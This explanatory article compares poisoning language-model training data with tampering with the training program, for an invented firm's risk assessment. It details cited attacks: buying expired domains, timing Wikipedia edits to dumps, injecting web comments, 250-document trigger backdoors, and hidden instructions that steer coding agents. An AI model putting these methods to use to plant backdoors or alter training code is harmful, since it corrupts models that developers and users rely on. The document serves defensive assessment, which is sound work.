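# Poisoning a model through its training program or through its training data: the two threat models compared

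## Training runs and the two ways to poison them

Poisoning is deliberate interference with a machine learning model during training. The damage usually appears later, when the model is in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the idea to 2006, when researchers misled a system that learned to write detection signatures for computer worms by generating fake suspicious network traffic. Those researchers supplied bad examples, but an attacker can also leave the examples alone and change the software that learns from them. Anyone judging how exposed a training run is needs to keep the two methods apart, because they require different access and leave traces in different places.

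### One training step

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Given the beginning of a text, it returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each following the same procedure, until those probabilities fit the training text.

A step starts with a batch, a small group of examples from the data. The model makes its predictions for the batch, and the program compares them with what the text really contains. The result is the loss, a single number that measures the error. For models that generate text, the usual loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

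L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ log p(correct token)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together and N for the number of tokens in the batch. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to the sum; at 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 1 it adds nothing. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) use a loss of this kind for code generation in *Security of Language Models for Code*, a review of attacks on models that read and write software. They describe training as the search for the θ with the lowest average loss over the training set.

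The program then computes the gradient, g, which records for each parameter how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Last, a component called the optimizer moves every parameter the opposite way:

θ′ = θ − η · g

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Practical optimizers add refinements, such as running averages of past gradients, but work on the same principle. The process then repeats with the next batch.

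A model with a single parameter shows the arithmetic. Suppose it predicts y = θx, θ is currently 1, and the training example has x = 2 and y = 6. The model predicts 2, so the squared-error loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, one update raises θ to 1.8, and the loss on the same example falls to 5.76.

Now suppose a batch holds four such examples and an attacker replaces one of them with x = 2, y = −6. The new example has a gradient of +32, but the batch average is −4, so θ moves only to 1.2. The model still learns the right thing, but more slowly, and the program has run correctly. If the attacker instead leaves all four examples intact and changes a minus sign in the optimizer to a plus, θ drops to 0.2 and the loss nearly doubles, to 31.36, yet a reviewer who read all four examples would find nothing wrong with them.

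The toy case exaggerates both what an attacker could get away with by changing the program and how well honest examples dilute a bad one. A real attacker wouldn't flip the sign, because the rising loss would reveal the change within minutes. The honest examples dilute the bad one so well because all four examples adjust the same parameter. A model with billions of parameters can learn a special response to a rare phrase that no honest example contains, so the honest examples dilute that response much less.

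### What counts as data and what counts as program

The training program is everything that turns data into a model. It includes more than the training script, and some of its parts look like data at first.

| Part of the run | Side |
|---|---|
| Web pages, written examples, labels | Data |
| Filters, tokenizer, data loader | Program |
| Code for the model's layers, the loss and the optimizer | Program |
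| Learning rate, batch size, random seed | Program |
| Numerical and machine-learning libraries | Program |
| Parameters saved during or after the run | Neither: they are the product |

The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, is distributed as a file of text fragments, but it determines how the model receives every document. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) places tokenizers in the software supply chain, alongside model-loading scripts and third-party packages, and notes that a manipulated tokenizer can change how dangerous strings are segmented. The data loader is also hard to classify, because someone who rewrites it can add examples to each batch while the dataset on disk stays clean. The model then learns from poisoned examples, but this attack belongs with poisoning through the program because the attacker changed code and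 a check of the stored dataset would miss it.

Model code is easy to forget because it often comes with a downloaded model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes a victim who controls all the training scripts, data preprocessing and frameworks but must run the attacker's code to load the model. The hidden logic runs during ordinary fine-tuning, and the attacker needs no further access. The victim's training program is therefore compromised even though nobody has touched the training scripts.

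Data injection adds attacker-written examples to the training data without changing the program. Program tampering alters the training program so that the resulting model, or the run itself, serves the attacker.

Data injection is one form of data poisoning, which covers any manipulation of the training data or its sources. *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023), a taxonomy from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), divides the manipulation of training datasets into injection, modification of existing examples, and manipulation of labels. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) defines data poisoning more narrowly, as the injection of malicious samples, and assumes that the attacker has access to the training set. Publishing a web page may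 be enough to get that access. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites research in which attackers who alter some of the available training data can steer a large language model without direct access to the model.

The distinction between examples and labels matters less for language models than for the classifiers that researchers studied in much of the early work. An attacker who submits a malicious file to a virus-scanning service usually cannot choose the label the service gives it. In web text, the label is the next token, so an attacker who writes a page controls both the examples and the labels.

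### Three harms

Either attack can aim at malfunction, leakage or wasted computation.

Malfunction is the broadest of the three. A model may get worse at everything, fail on a few inputs the attacker picked, or carry a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature called the trigger. Kawamoto and colleagues separately list "functionality change", where the model learns to do something its developer never intended. In their example, a model trained on a large amount of biased text produces discriminatory output. For an assessor this is also malfunction, because the model no longer does what its owner built it to do.

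Leakage means that confidential information, most often the training data, gets out. Wasted computation means that the owner pays for processor time and energy that do no useful work.

Other classifications give much the same list. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, describes known attacks on AI systems for readers without a background in AI security. The Japanese version links eleven types of attack to information leakage, system compromise and wasted computing resources, and matches these to the three classic aims of information security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The match is loose, since a malfunction can fall under either integrity or availability. Vassilev and colleagues file a poisoned model that fails on everything under availability, because nobody can use it, and one that fails on selected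 inputs under integrity.

The AIST taxonomy is the most useful for a comparison because it lists the same harms for data poisoning and model poisoning: malfunction, functionality change, resource exhaustion, and the embedding of sensitive information for later disclosure. Either kind of attack can in principle cause any of these harms, but the list doesn't show how many examples or how much access an attacker would need.

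Kawamoto and colleagues consider only harm that reaches the victim through the trained model, which also leaves a gap on the program side. They count resource exhaustion only while the system is in operation, and they treat the theft of training data from the development environment as a conventional security problem outside their scope. But an altered training program can do damage during training. It can copy the training data to an outside server in the first hour of the run, or waste processor time for weeks, and the finished model might still be sound. The definition of program tampering therefore includes the run itself.

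### What "model poisoning" means

"Model poisoning" would be the obvious name for an attack on the training program, by analogy with data poisoning, but the term already has several meanings, and some of them don't involve the training program.

Kawamoto and colleagues use "model poisoning" to mean manipulating a pre-trained model supplied by a third party, the learning mechanism, or the trained model. The learning mechanism is their term for the software that develops a model from a dataset. It typically consists of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), training programs, test programs and development software. In one of their examples, an attacker exploits a weakness in a library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow to plant a backdoor in the library or in the model.

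NIST cuts the field differently, by what the attacker controls. For predictive systems, those that classify or forecast, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities:

- control of training data, by inserting or modifying samples;
- control of the model, meaning its parameters;
- control of the inputs at test time;
- a limit on labels, where the attacker cannot choose the labels of the poisoned samples;
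- control of source code, including the random number generator and third-party libraries;
- query access to the finished model.

The document lists control of training data, model and source code as separate capabilities, and program tampering falls under source code. But it does not keep them separate throughout. Its glossary defines model poisoning in one entry as an attack through control of the model's parameters, and in another as "modifying the training process itself". A passage on supply chains adds components in which suppliers have put malicious code. Its example is an attack on the randomness used in training, which counts as source-code control under the document's own list.

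The chapter on generative systems, which include language models, cuts the list of capabilities to four and drops source-code control. This omission does not mean that generative models are safe from altered code. The chapter notes that AI inherits the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain, then focuses on attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. The drafters probably left out source-code control because they considered bad code outside their subject. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* similarly assumes that conventional security measures are in place, and its example of an attack during training is data poisoning.

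Model poisoning has its own meaning in federated learning, where many clients train on their own data and send updates to a server that combines them into a shared model. There it means sending malicious updates, which a client can do without controlling the server's code. A draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282 (listed as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*), applies the term to manipulated "pre-trained components used in training". *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) lists training data, fine-tuning data, retrieval memory and model weights under a single category, "Data and Model Poisoning", but does not list training code.

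The wording matters in practice because a supplier who reports that it has checked for model poisoning may have scanned a weights file for backdoors, or filtered the updates from its clients, without checking any of its training script's dependencies. It helps to ask the supplier which of these it examined.

The comparison between data injection and program tampering concerns the learning mechanism, the second of three items that Kawamoto and colleagues name. "Model poisoning" is a broader class that also includes edited weights and malicious federated updates. The AIST learning mechanism includes test programs, which do not help turn data into a model, so they matter here mainly because an attacker could alter them to hide the damage. The AIST taxonomy covers only centralized supervised learning, in which each example comes with a correct answer, and Kawamoto and colleagues left other kinds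 of learning for later work. Applying the taxonomy to a language model that learns from raw web text therefore extends it, but the division between dataset and learning mechanism still applies.

Researchers have studied data poisoning more than model poisoning. Of the 16 papers on backdoors in code models that Chen and colleagues found up to August 2024, 13 studied data poisoning and 4 studied model poisoning, with some overlap. These counts cover only one part of the field and don't measure which attack is more dangerous, but they suggest that estimates for data injection will rest on more experiments.

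### An example pipeline

This comparison uses an invented firm as its example. The firm pretrains a language model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tunes it on 50,000 examples that contractors wrote, each a request with a good answer. It uses open-source training libraries and rents its processors from a cloud provider.

The firm has 20 tokens of text for every parameter, which is an ordinary ratio. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget, or about 21 tokens per parameter. The firm's pipeline is simpler than many real ones, which add further training on human preferences after fine-tuning.

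Suppose each pretraining batch holds a million tokens, so pretraining takes 140,000 steps. If the firm collects a hostile web page of 1,000 tokens once and uses each document once, the page appears in a single step. It makes up a thousandth of that batch and one part in 140 million of the whole dataset. An altered line in the optimizer runs in all 140,000 steps, unless the attacker has written it to wait for some condition. If the firm uses the same libraries for fine-tuning, the line runs again there, whereas the web page is not part of the fine-tuning data.

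An attacker can more easily supply a large share of the fine-tuning data than of the pretraining text. In a fine-tuning set of 50,000 examples, a contractor who writes 500 supplies 1 percent of the data. To supply 1 percent of the pretraining text, an attacker would need 1.4 billion tokens, or 1.4 million pages of 1,000 tokens each.

The rented processors hold both the data and the program throughout the training run. Whoever administers them may be able to change either one, so the processors don't belong solely to either threat model.

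## Finding out who can write to the data and who can write to the program

The example firm can't judge its exposure until it knows who could change each thing that goes into the training run. It has to list those things, which security assessors call assets, and find out who supplies each one, who else can change it before the run uses it, and how much of the run those people can see.

Kawamoto and colleagues provide a list of assets to start from. They match each asset to the parties who might supply it and treat every supplier as a possible attacker on what it supplies. They also count outsiders as possible attackers on every asset in development, and a firm's own developers on every one except the original sources of data. For the example firm, their list looks like this:

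| Asset | At the example firm | Possible attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Websites | Outsiders; whoever runs the site |
| Dataset | Filtered web text; 50,000 fine-tuning examples | Outsiders; the firm's developers; data suppliers |
| Pre-trained model | None, because the firm trains its own | Outsiders; developers; the model's supplier |
| Learning mechanism | Training scripts, settings, libraries | Outsiders; developers; suppliers of the software |
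| Trained model | Saved parameters | Outsiders; developers |

The list omits the rented processors because it covers the computing environment only once the finished system is in use. Kawamoto and colleagues count platforms that train models as a service among the suppliers of the learning mechanism, but the example firm rents machines and runs its own code on them. The firm should add a row for the processors and list the cloud provider's administrators as possible attackers.

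Each entry needs more than the supplier's name, since several parties can handle the data. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, distinguishes changes to data at the supplier, in transit and in storage. The firm's fine-tuning examples go through all three stages. A contractor writes an example on an agency's website, the agency sends a file to the firm, and the firm's engineers convert the file and store it until the data loader reads it. The contractor sees the instructions and his own examples. An agency employee sees everybody's examples, and an engineer with access to the storage probably sees the training settings as well.

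Kawamoto and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and its settings may not need to manipulate the data as much. They also warn that attackers may alter the validation and test data so that the developer misses the attack. The firm should therefore list its test sets too, even though the model never learns from them.

### Expired domains

Anyone can write a web page, but an attacker also has to get it into a particular dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) introduces two ways to do this.

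One attack, split-view poisoning, works on datasets that consist of a list of web addresses, such as LAION-400M, which lists the addresses and captions of about 400 million images. Users have to download the images themselves, sometimes years after the publisher compiled the list. By then, some of the domains (the registered names in web addresses) have expired. An attacker can buy an expired domain and serve a new image from the old address. The caption stays the same because it is part of the list.

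Carlini and colleagues counted a domain as expired if four lookups failed, from two data centres in May and August 2022, and as buyable if a registrar also had it for sale. They found that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar list. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 to 0.61 percent of each of 13 datasets, according to their results table, though their text gives 0.02 to 0.79 percent for ten. Older lists tended to be more exposed, but $1,000 would have bought 0.1 percent of COYO-700M even on the day it came out, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses and some domains had expired in the meantime.

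This attack harms only people who download the images after an attacker buys the domains. To find out how many people still do, the researchers bought six domains from each of the ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Publishers have since partly fixed this vulnerability. Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. Carlini and colleagues also added hash checking to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. But the check is optional, and three datasets released after the researchers first published their results have no hashes.

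The check can also discard a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those still matched the originals. A strict check would throw out the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless images that somebody had resized or re-encoded, so users have a reason to leave the check off.

The example firm trains on text, and split-view poisoning threatens it only if it downloads a list of web addresses and fetches the pages itself. If the firm instead uses stored text from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the web, an attacker gains nothing by buying a domain after the crawl. Buying one before the crawl could still work, but the attacker would have to guess which pages the crawler will visit and which of those the firm will keep.

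### Edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots

The other method, frontrunning, exploits datasets that copy a site on a known schedule. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time will probably be gone before anyone copies the page. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to scrape the live site, however, and offers regular snapshots called dumps instead. At the time of the study, a dump of the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day to work through the articles in a fixed order. An attacker could therefore estimate when it would reach a given article:

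expected time = start of this dump + (article's time in the last dump − start of the last dump)

Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit but not the time at which it copied an article into the last dump. Carlini and colleagues could work out the copy time to within 27 minutes on average by checking which edits were in the dump and which had come too late. Their forecasts of the article's copy time in the next dump were mostly right to within about half an hour. About 32 percent of reversions took more than an hour, so many bad edits could survive until the copy.

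They concluded that an attacker who tried once on every English article would get a bad edit into the dump for at least 6.5 percent of them, or about one attempt in 15. The figure for other languages ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these shares. But an attacker who cares about only a few articles would be more concerned with the success rate per attempt than with the share of the encyclopedia, and could try again after each reversion.

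Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order, or delaying the release of each dump while trusted editors cleaned it. Volunteers reverse about half of all bad edits within five minutes and about 90 percent within a day, so even a one-day delay would remove most of them.

Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, has changed its dumps since then, but apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 it released a new export and cut both the old and new exports to once a month, according to a task log (Wikimedia, 2026). The aims in Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* are to guarantee service levels and retire the old export, with no mention of poisoning. The January log also has no mention of a random order or a review period.

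The article-by-article forecast may not work on the new export, because the export draws on a table of current revisions that Wikimedia updates every day, as Wikimedia's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) explains. An attacker might instead aim for the daily update. The new files also come with checksums, according to Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025), but a checksum only confirms that a download matches what Wikimedia published, so it wouldn't reveal a bad edit in the dump.

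Attackers now have fewer dumps to target, but an assessor shouldn't assume the risk is gone. The old job that produces the file of articles is still running, and some tools fetch the newest dump by default. In the usage example for NVIDIA's data-preparation tool Curator, leaving the date unset selects the latest dump.

### Comment sections

Wikipedia once made up most of the training text for some language models, but it accounts for only 0.067 percent of documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). They found that an attacker could instead add text to other web pages through public comment sections. The attacker they consider has no access to the training code, data or parameters and doesn't know which pages the crawler will visit, but can post comments automatically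 and test them against publicly released filters.

A comment reaches the training data only if the page has a comment section, the software that extracts the page's text keeps the comment, and the developer's filters keep the page. Graf and colleagues estimated each probability and multiplied them:

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first number comes from a scan of 181,857 crawled pages, of which 3.4 percent had comments. To get the second, the researchers replaced real comments in stored pages with their own text, so they didn't have to post anything, and then ran a standard text extractor. The third combines the pass rates of three filters applied in sequence. Rule-based filters kept 28.8 percent of the pages with comments, a language filter kept 40.4 percent of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1 percent of what remained.

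An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, the number an earlier experiment found sufficient for a backdoor. Most of those pages have no comment section, and only about 6,300 would accept a comment. Most of the work is therefore finding places to post, which software can do.

The estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. The first factor counts all comment sections, including those that require a login or a moderator's approval. The calculation also assumes that the developer uses every page that passes the filters. If the example firm needs only a tenth of them, the attacker has to try ten times as many pages.

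Advertisements turned out to be useless for this purpose. An attacker can pay to place them on other people's pages, but the plain text that the crawler collects doesn't include their content.

### Contractors, users and dataset hubs

A dishonest contractor doesn't have to get poisoned examples past a crawler or guess which ones the firm will keep, because the firm commissioned the examples and will use most of them. When one company collects the data and another labels it, as in one of OWASP's examples, both belong on the list of who can write to the data.

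Training on user feedback would let many more people write to the data. The example firm doesn't do this, but if it adds a stage that learns from users' ratings, anyone with an account could influence the model. OWASP gives the example of fake accounts that post positive reviews so that a system recommends a product more often. Such an attacker can also see the system's responses and adjust the next batch of entries.

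Dataset hubs are websites where people publish datasets for others to download. The publisher, or anyone who steals the publisher's password, controls every example and may be able to replace the files later. But publishers usually don't know who will download a dataset or what other data users will mix with it. A supplier that deals directly with the firm may know both.

### People who can change the program

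The firm's own engineers are the most obvious people to list, since many of them can change the training scripts and see the data, the settings and the progress of the run. Few outsiders have as much access. The firm should check each person's actual permissions, because a job title may not show what someone can change.

The maintainers of the open-source libraries come next. The training script loads libraries, these load other libraries, and the code in all of them normally runs with the same permissions as the script. A maintainer can put harmful code in a new version without knowing that the firm exists. Such a maintainer is a blind attacker, one who changes the training code but sees neither the data, nor the run, nor the finished model. (Kawamoto and colleagues use "blind" differently, for an attacker who can't send queries to a finished model.)

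A list of the libraries that the training script loads will probably miss some packages that could reach the training data. OWASP points out that data scientists also install packages in notebooks (interactive documents for writing and running code), which the usual supply-chain checks often don't scan. Notebooks may run close to the real training data, so a harmful package there could reach the data even if the training script never loads it.

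Build systems turn source code into the packages that people install. Whoever controls a build system can add code to a package without changing the public source, so an engineer who reads the source won't find the added code. The firm has to consider the build systems of its libraries and its own build system, which assembles the software image that runs on the rented processors.

Some companies outsource the whole training process. According to Kawamoto and colleagues, the supplier of the learning mechanism can be an outside developer who trains the model under contract, or a platform that offers training as a service. Such a supplier receives the data, runs its own program on it and returns a finished model. It could change either the data or the program, and the customer, who sees only the model, would have trouble telling which it had changed.

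The cloud provider's administrators may have access to both the data and the program, but they would also need to understand the firm's code to change the model in a particular way. Copying data or wasting processor time takes much less knowledge.

Carlini and colleagues could put a price on their attack because registrars publish domain prices. Access to the training program has no published price, so an assessor has to estimate the cost by judging how carefully a library's maintainers guard their accounts, how many engineers can approve a change, and whether an insider is willing to cheat.

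### When AI systems write the training code

AI systems now write code too. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is self-reported, and because it covers all merged code, it doesn't show how much of the training program Claude wrote.

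*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) describes coding agents as working inside code repositories and command lines, and lists the security concerns there as file access, code changes, command execution and the discovery of secrets such as passwords. An agent with these powers belongs on the firm's list. So do the people who can influence it, and there may be many of them. A stranger can write a bug report or a page of library documentation and hide instructions in it for any agent that reads it. If the agent follows them, the stranger has changed the program without permission to edit it. The company that supplies the agent's model can also influence the code. So can anyone who poisoned that model's training data, in which case data injection at one company leads to program tampering at another.

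None of these people can be sure of success, because the altered code still has to pass the firm's tests and review. But agents can produce more code than engineers have time to read closely, so review may catch less. If an agent works from an engineer's account, its changes may also carry the engineer's name, and the firm won't be able to tell later which of the two wrote a line. The firm should record separately whether an agent can only propose changes or can also merge them and start a training run.

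### Writing, watching and using

The list so far mainly covers write access. Two other kinds of access matter, and people often wrongly assume that an attacker who has one kind has them all. Access to the training run while it happens lets the attacker see whether the change is working and whether it has disturbed the loss. The attacker may also need access to the deployed model to use a backdoor. Kawamoto and colleagues note that backdoor attacks require malicious action twice, during development and during operation.

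The stranger who posts comments can't see the firm's training data, so he won't know whether his text got through the filters until the firm releases a model. If the firm keeps the model for internal use, he may never find out. He might still be able to activate a backdoor, for instance if the model reads e-mails from outside the firm and he puts the trigger in one.

Other aims don't require the attacker to have access to the model. Graf and colleagues tested poison that makes a model favour one company over a competitor, and ordinary users would receive those answers without anyone typing a trigger. Code that wastes processor time during training also works without that access.

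Someone who can change the training program, such as a library maintainer, can sometimes use that access to observe training, even if they couldn't before. Altered code can record the loss and, if the machines can connect to the internet, send it out along with training examples. A poisoned web page can't do this, because the training program processes it as text and doesn't run it, so a person who only injects data learns nothing until the model is in use.

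The figures in the table below come from the two studies of web data, and the other costs are judgments. If the firm sells public access to its model, everyone in the table can use a trigger on it.

| Attacker | Can write to | Knows about the run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger posting comments | Web text, with little control over which pages | Public filters at most | About 190,000 pages to try for 250 documents |
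| Buyer of expired domains | Files behind a published list of addresses | The list | $60 for 0.01 percent of LAION-400M |
| Wikipedia editor | Articles in a dump | The dump schedule | No fee; about 15 attempts per success in English |
| Contractor | Own share of the fine-tuning examples | Instructions and own examples | None; the firm pays |
| Publisher on a dataset hub | A whole dataset | Usually nothing | Making a dataset that people want |
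| Library maintainer | Program | Nothing, unless the code sends it out | A trusted role in the project, or a stolen account |
| Person steering a coding agent | Program, if the change passes review | What the agent reveals | Low to try; success uncertain |
| Engineer at the firm | Program, often data too | Most or all of it | Getting the job; risk of prosecution |
| Outsourced trainer | Data and program | Everything | Risk of losing the business |
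| Cloud administrator | Possibly data and program | Possibly everything | An inside position, or a break-in |

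## Estimating what injected data can do to a model's behaviour

An attacker who gets text into the training data still has to change what the model does. The amount of text needed depends on the kind of malfunction the attacker wants, so an estimate for general degradation doesn't apply to backdoors or to specific errors the attacker chooses.

### General degradation, chosen errors and backdoors

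Researchers often measure general degradation by perplexity, which is the average loss L in another form:

perplexity = e^L

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it had to pick each token from four equally likely candidates. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) defines the damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

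Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1

Here ε is the share of pretraining tokens that the attacker has corrupted. If perplexity rises from 10 to 11, Δ is 0.1. In the experiments, Δ roughly followed a power of ε, with an exponent that varied with the model and the length of training. General damage therefore depends on the attacker's share of the data, which a firm can reduce by collecting more honest text. The firm would probably notice severe damage anyway, because engineers watch the loss throughout the run.

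An error chosen by the attacker is harder to notice, because ordinary tests are unlikely to cover its subject. The model might recommend one brand of printer over another, or get the length of a river wrong. The error needs no trigger, so it reaches every user who asks about that subject. Researchers measure it by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to two answers, one that suits the attacker and one that doesn't.

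The attack success rate measures how often a backdoor works when the trigger is present. The attacker also needs the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent, or somebody will find the problem in testing. Some researchers therefore also test near-triggers, which are strings that resemble the trigger, because a backdoor that responds to these too is easier to discover by accident.

### The attacker's two-level problem

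In principle, an attacker can calculate the best examples to inject. Let D be the honest data, P the attacker's examples, and A a number that is low when the finished model does what the attacker wants. The attacker then faces one optimization inside another:

outer level: choose P, with at most k examples, to minimize A(θ*(P))

inner level: θ*(P) = the θ that minimizes the loss L on D and P together

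The attacker can influence the model's parameters only through the examples it injects, so it has to predict what parameters the firm's training would produce for each possible set of injected examples, P.

With the one-parameter model y = θx, it is easy to calculate what data an attacker needs to inject. Suppose the honest data are three examples with x = 2 and y = 6. The θ with the lowest squared error is Σxy / Σx², which is 3. An attacker who wants θ to be 1 can add a fourth example with x = 2 and choose its y. The best-fitting θ is then (36 + 2y) / 16, which equals 1 when y = −10.

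No such formula exists for a language model. The direct way to find out what a given P does is to train on it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one pretraining run of a 4-billion-parameter model took 4.5 days on 16 high-end processors. Trying 100 versions of P would take the same machines more than a year. Attackers can use gradients to estimate the effect of small changes without retraining, but they need a model similar to the victim's, and a stranger who posts on the web may know neither the model nor the rest of the data.

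Attackers of large models therefore usually skip the calculation. They write many documents in which the trigger and the wanted behaviour appear together, and rely on ordinary training to teach the association, since learning it helps the model predict those documents. They do not need to know the model's design. The resulting documents are probably not the best possible P, so a successful experiment shows how many documents are enough, but a better attack might need fewer.

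A few researchers do optimize the examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who used gradients to make a model learn responses to particular prompts that never appear in the training data. A defender could not detect this attack by searching the data for those prompts.

Optimization also matters in clean-label poisoning, where every poisoned example has a correct label. Attackers may have no control over the labels, as when they submit files to a virus-scanning service that assigns its own, or they may want the examples to pass inspection. Against an image classifier, an attacker can slightly change correctly labelled pictures so that training on them alters the model's decision about some other picture. The attacker usually finds these changes by approximately solving the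 two-level problem on a substitute model. Attackers who poison web text are not restricted to correct labels. The nearest equivalent for a language model is text in which nothing looks wrong, which a dishonest contractor whose work is reviewed would have reason to write.

Clean data can strengthen a backdoor as well as dilute it, so reviewers who judge examples one at a time can miss dangers other than disguised examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that failed to produce a backdoor. When they mixed the same examples with clean ones of the same task and format, the backdoor became reliable. Their explanation, which they illustrate with a toy model, is that the poisoned examples alone don't reveal which feature goes with the bad behaviour. The clean examples reveal that it is the trigger, because they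 show the same task with neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

### 250 documents

The estimate for comment sections relied on a figure of 250 documents from Souly and colleagues, a group from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight set-ups. For each set-up, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data, and they ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

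Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted a model that writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish, which they call a denial-of-service attack. They chose this attack because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers becomes visible only after later training has taught the model to refuse.

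Souly and colleagues had the model continue each of 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity per token of the two sets of continuations. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity was more than 50 higher with the trigger, because text is noticeably degraded at that level.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. At the standard ratio, the largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no clear difference. The backdoor also appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in models of different sizes, most consistently in the runs with 500.

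The example firm's model, with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, matches one of the tested set-ups. The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them amount to 420,000 tokens:

420,000 / 140,000,000,000 = 0.000003, or 0.0003 percent

If the poisoned documents were spread at random over 140,000 training steps, one would appear about every 560 steps and make up less than 0.2 percent of its batch. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, for example 0.1 percent. For this firm, that would be 140 million tokens, or about 83,000 documents of the same length. An assessor who used the old assumption would overestimate the number of documents the attacker needs by a factor of more than 300.

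The figure of 250 doesn't carry over directly to every way of injecting data. The comments that Graf and colleagues inserted into stored pages averaged 37.5 words, far less than 1,680 tokens, and sat among other people's text. It is unknown whether 250 such comments would plant the same backdoor, so the earlier estimate of 190,000 pages to try may be too low.

Souly and colleagues also tested a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. To save money, they resumed training an open model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent, and again the number of poisoned examples seen mattered much more than their share. Each one had less effect when many were packed into the same batch. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates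 to learn the behaviour, which would suit an attacker whose documents arrive one by one.

Further clean training weakened this backdoor. Once the attack success rate was close to 100 percent, the researchers trained on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and the rate slowly fell. The speed depended on how they distributed the poison, but they did not draw a general rule because they had only three cases. In a separate test near the end of Pythia's run, they trained on five entirely poisoned batches and then returned to clean data. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training. The model soon stopped responding to near-triggers, which made the remaining backdoor harder to find.

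The example firm can't rely on such a decline during pretraining, because the poisoned documents are scattered randomly through the run and the last one comes, on average, only a few hundred steps before the end. Any long stretch of clean training has to come after pretraining.

### Fine-tuning takes fewer examples

Fine-tuning gave a similar result with smaller numbers. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that it would refuse harmful requests but comply when the trigger followed them. The amount of clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and had little effect on the attack. They fitted an equation to the success rate, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned examples:

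attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

As β grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and n hardly matters. If the equation is right, an attacker who faces 100,000 examples instead of 1,000 needs only three or four more poisoned ones to reach the same success rate. The researchers warn that other equations could fit the same data, so the formula summarises their runs and shouldn't be used to predict results far outside them.

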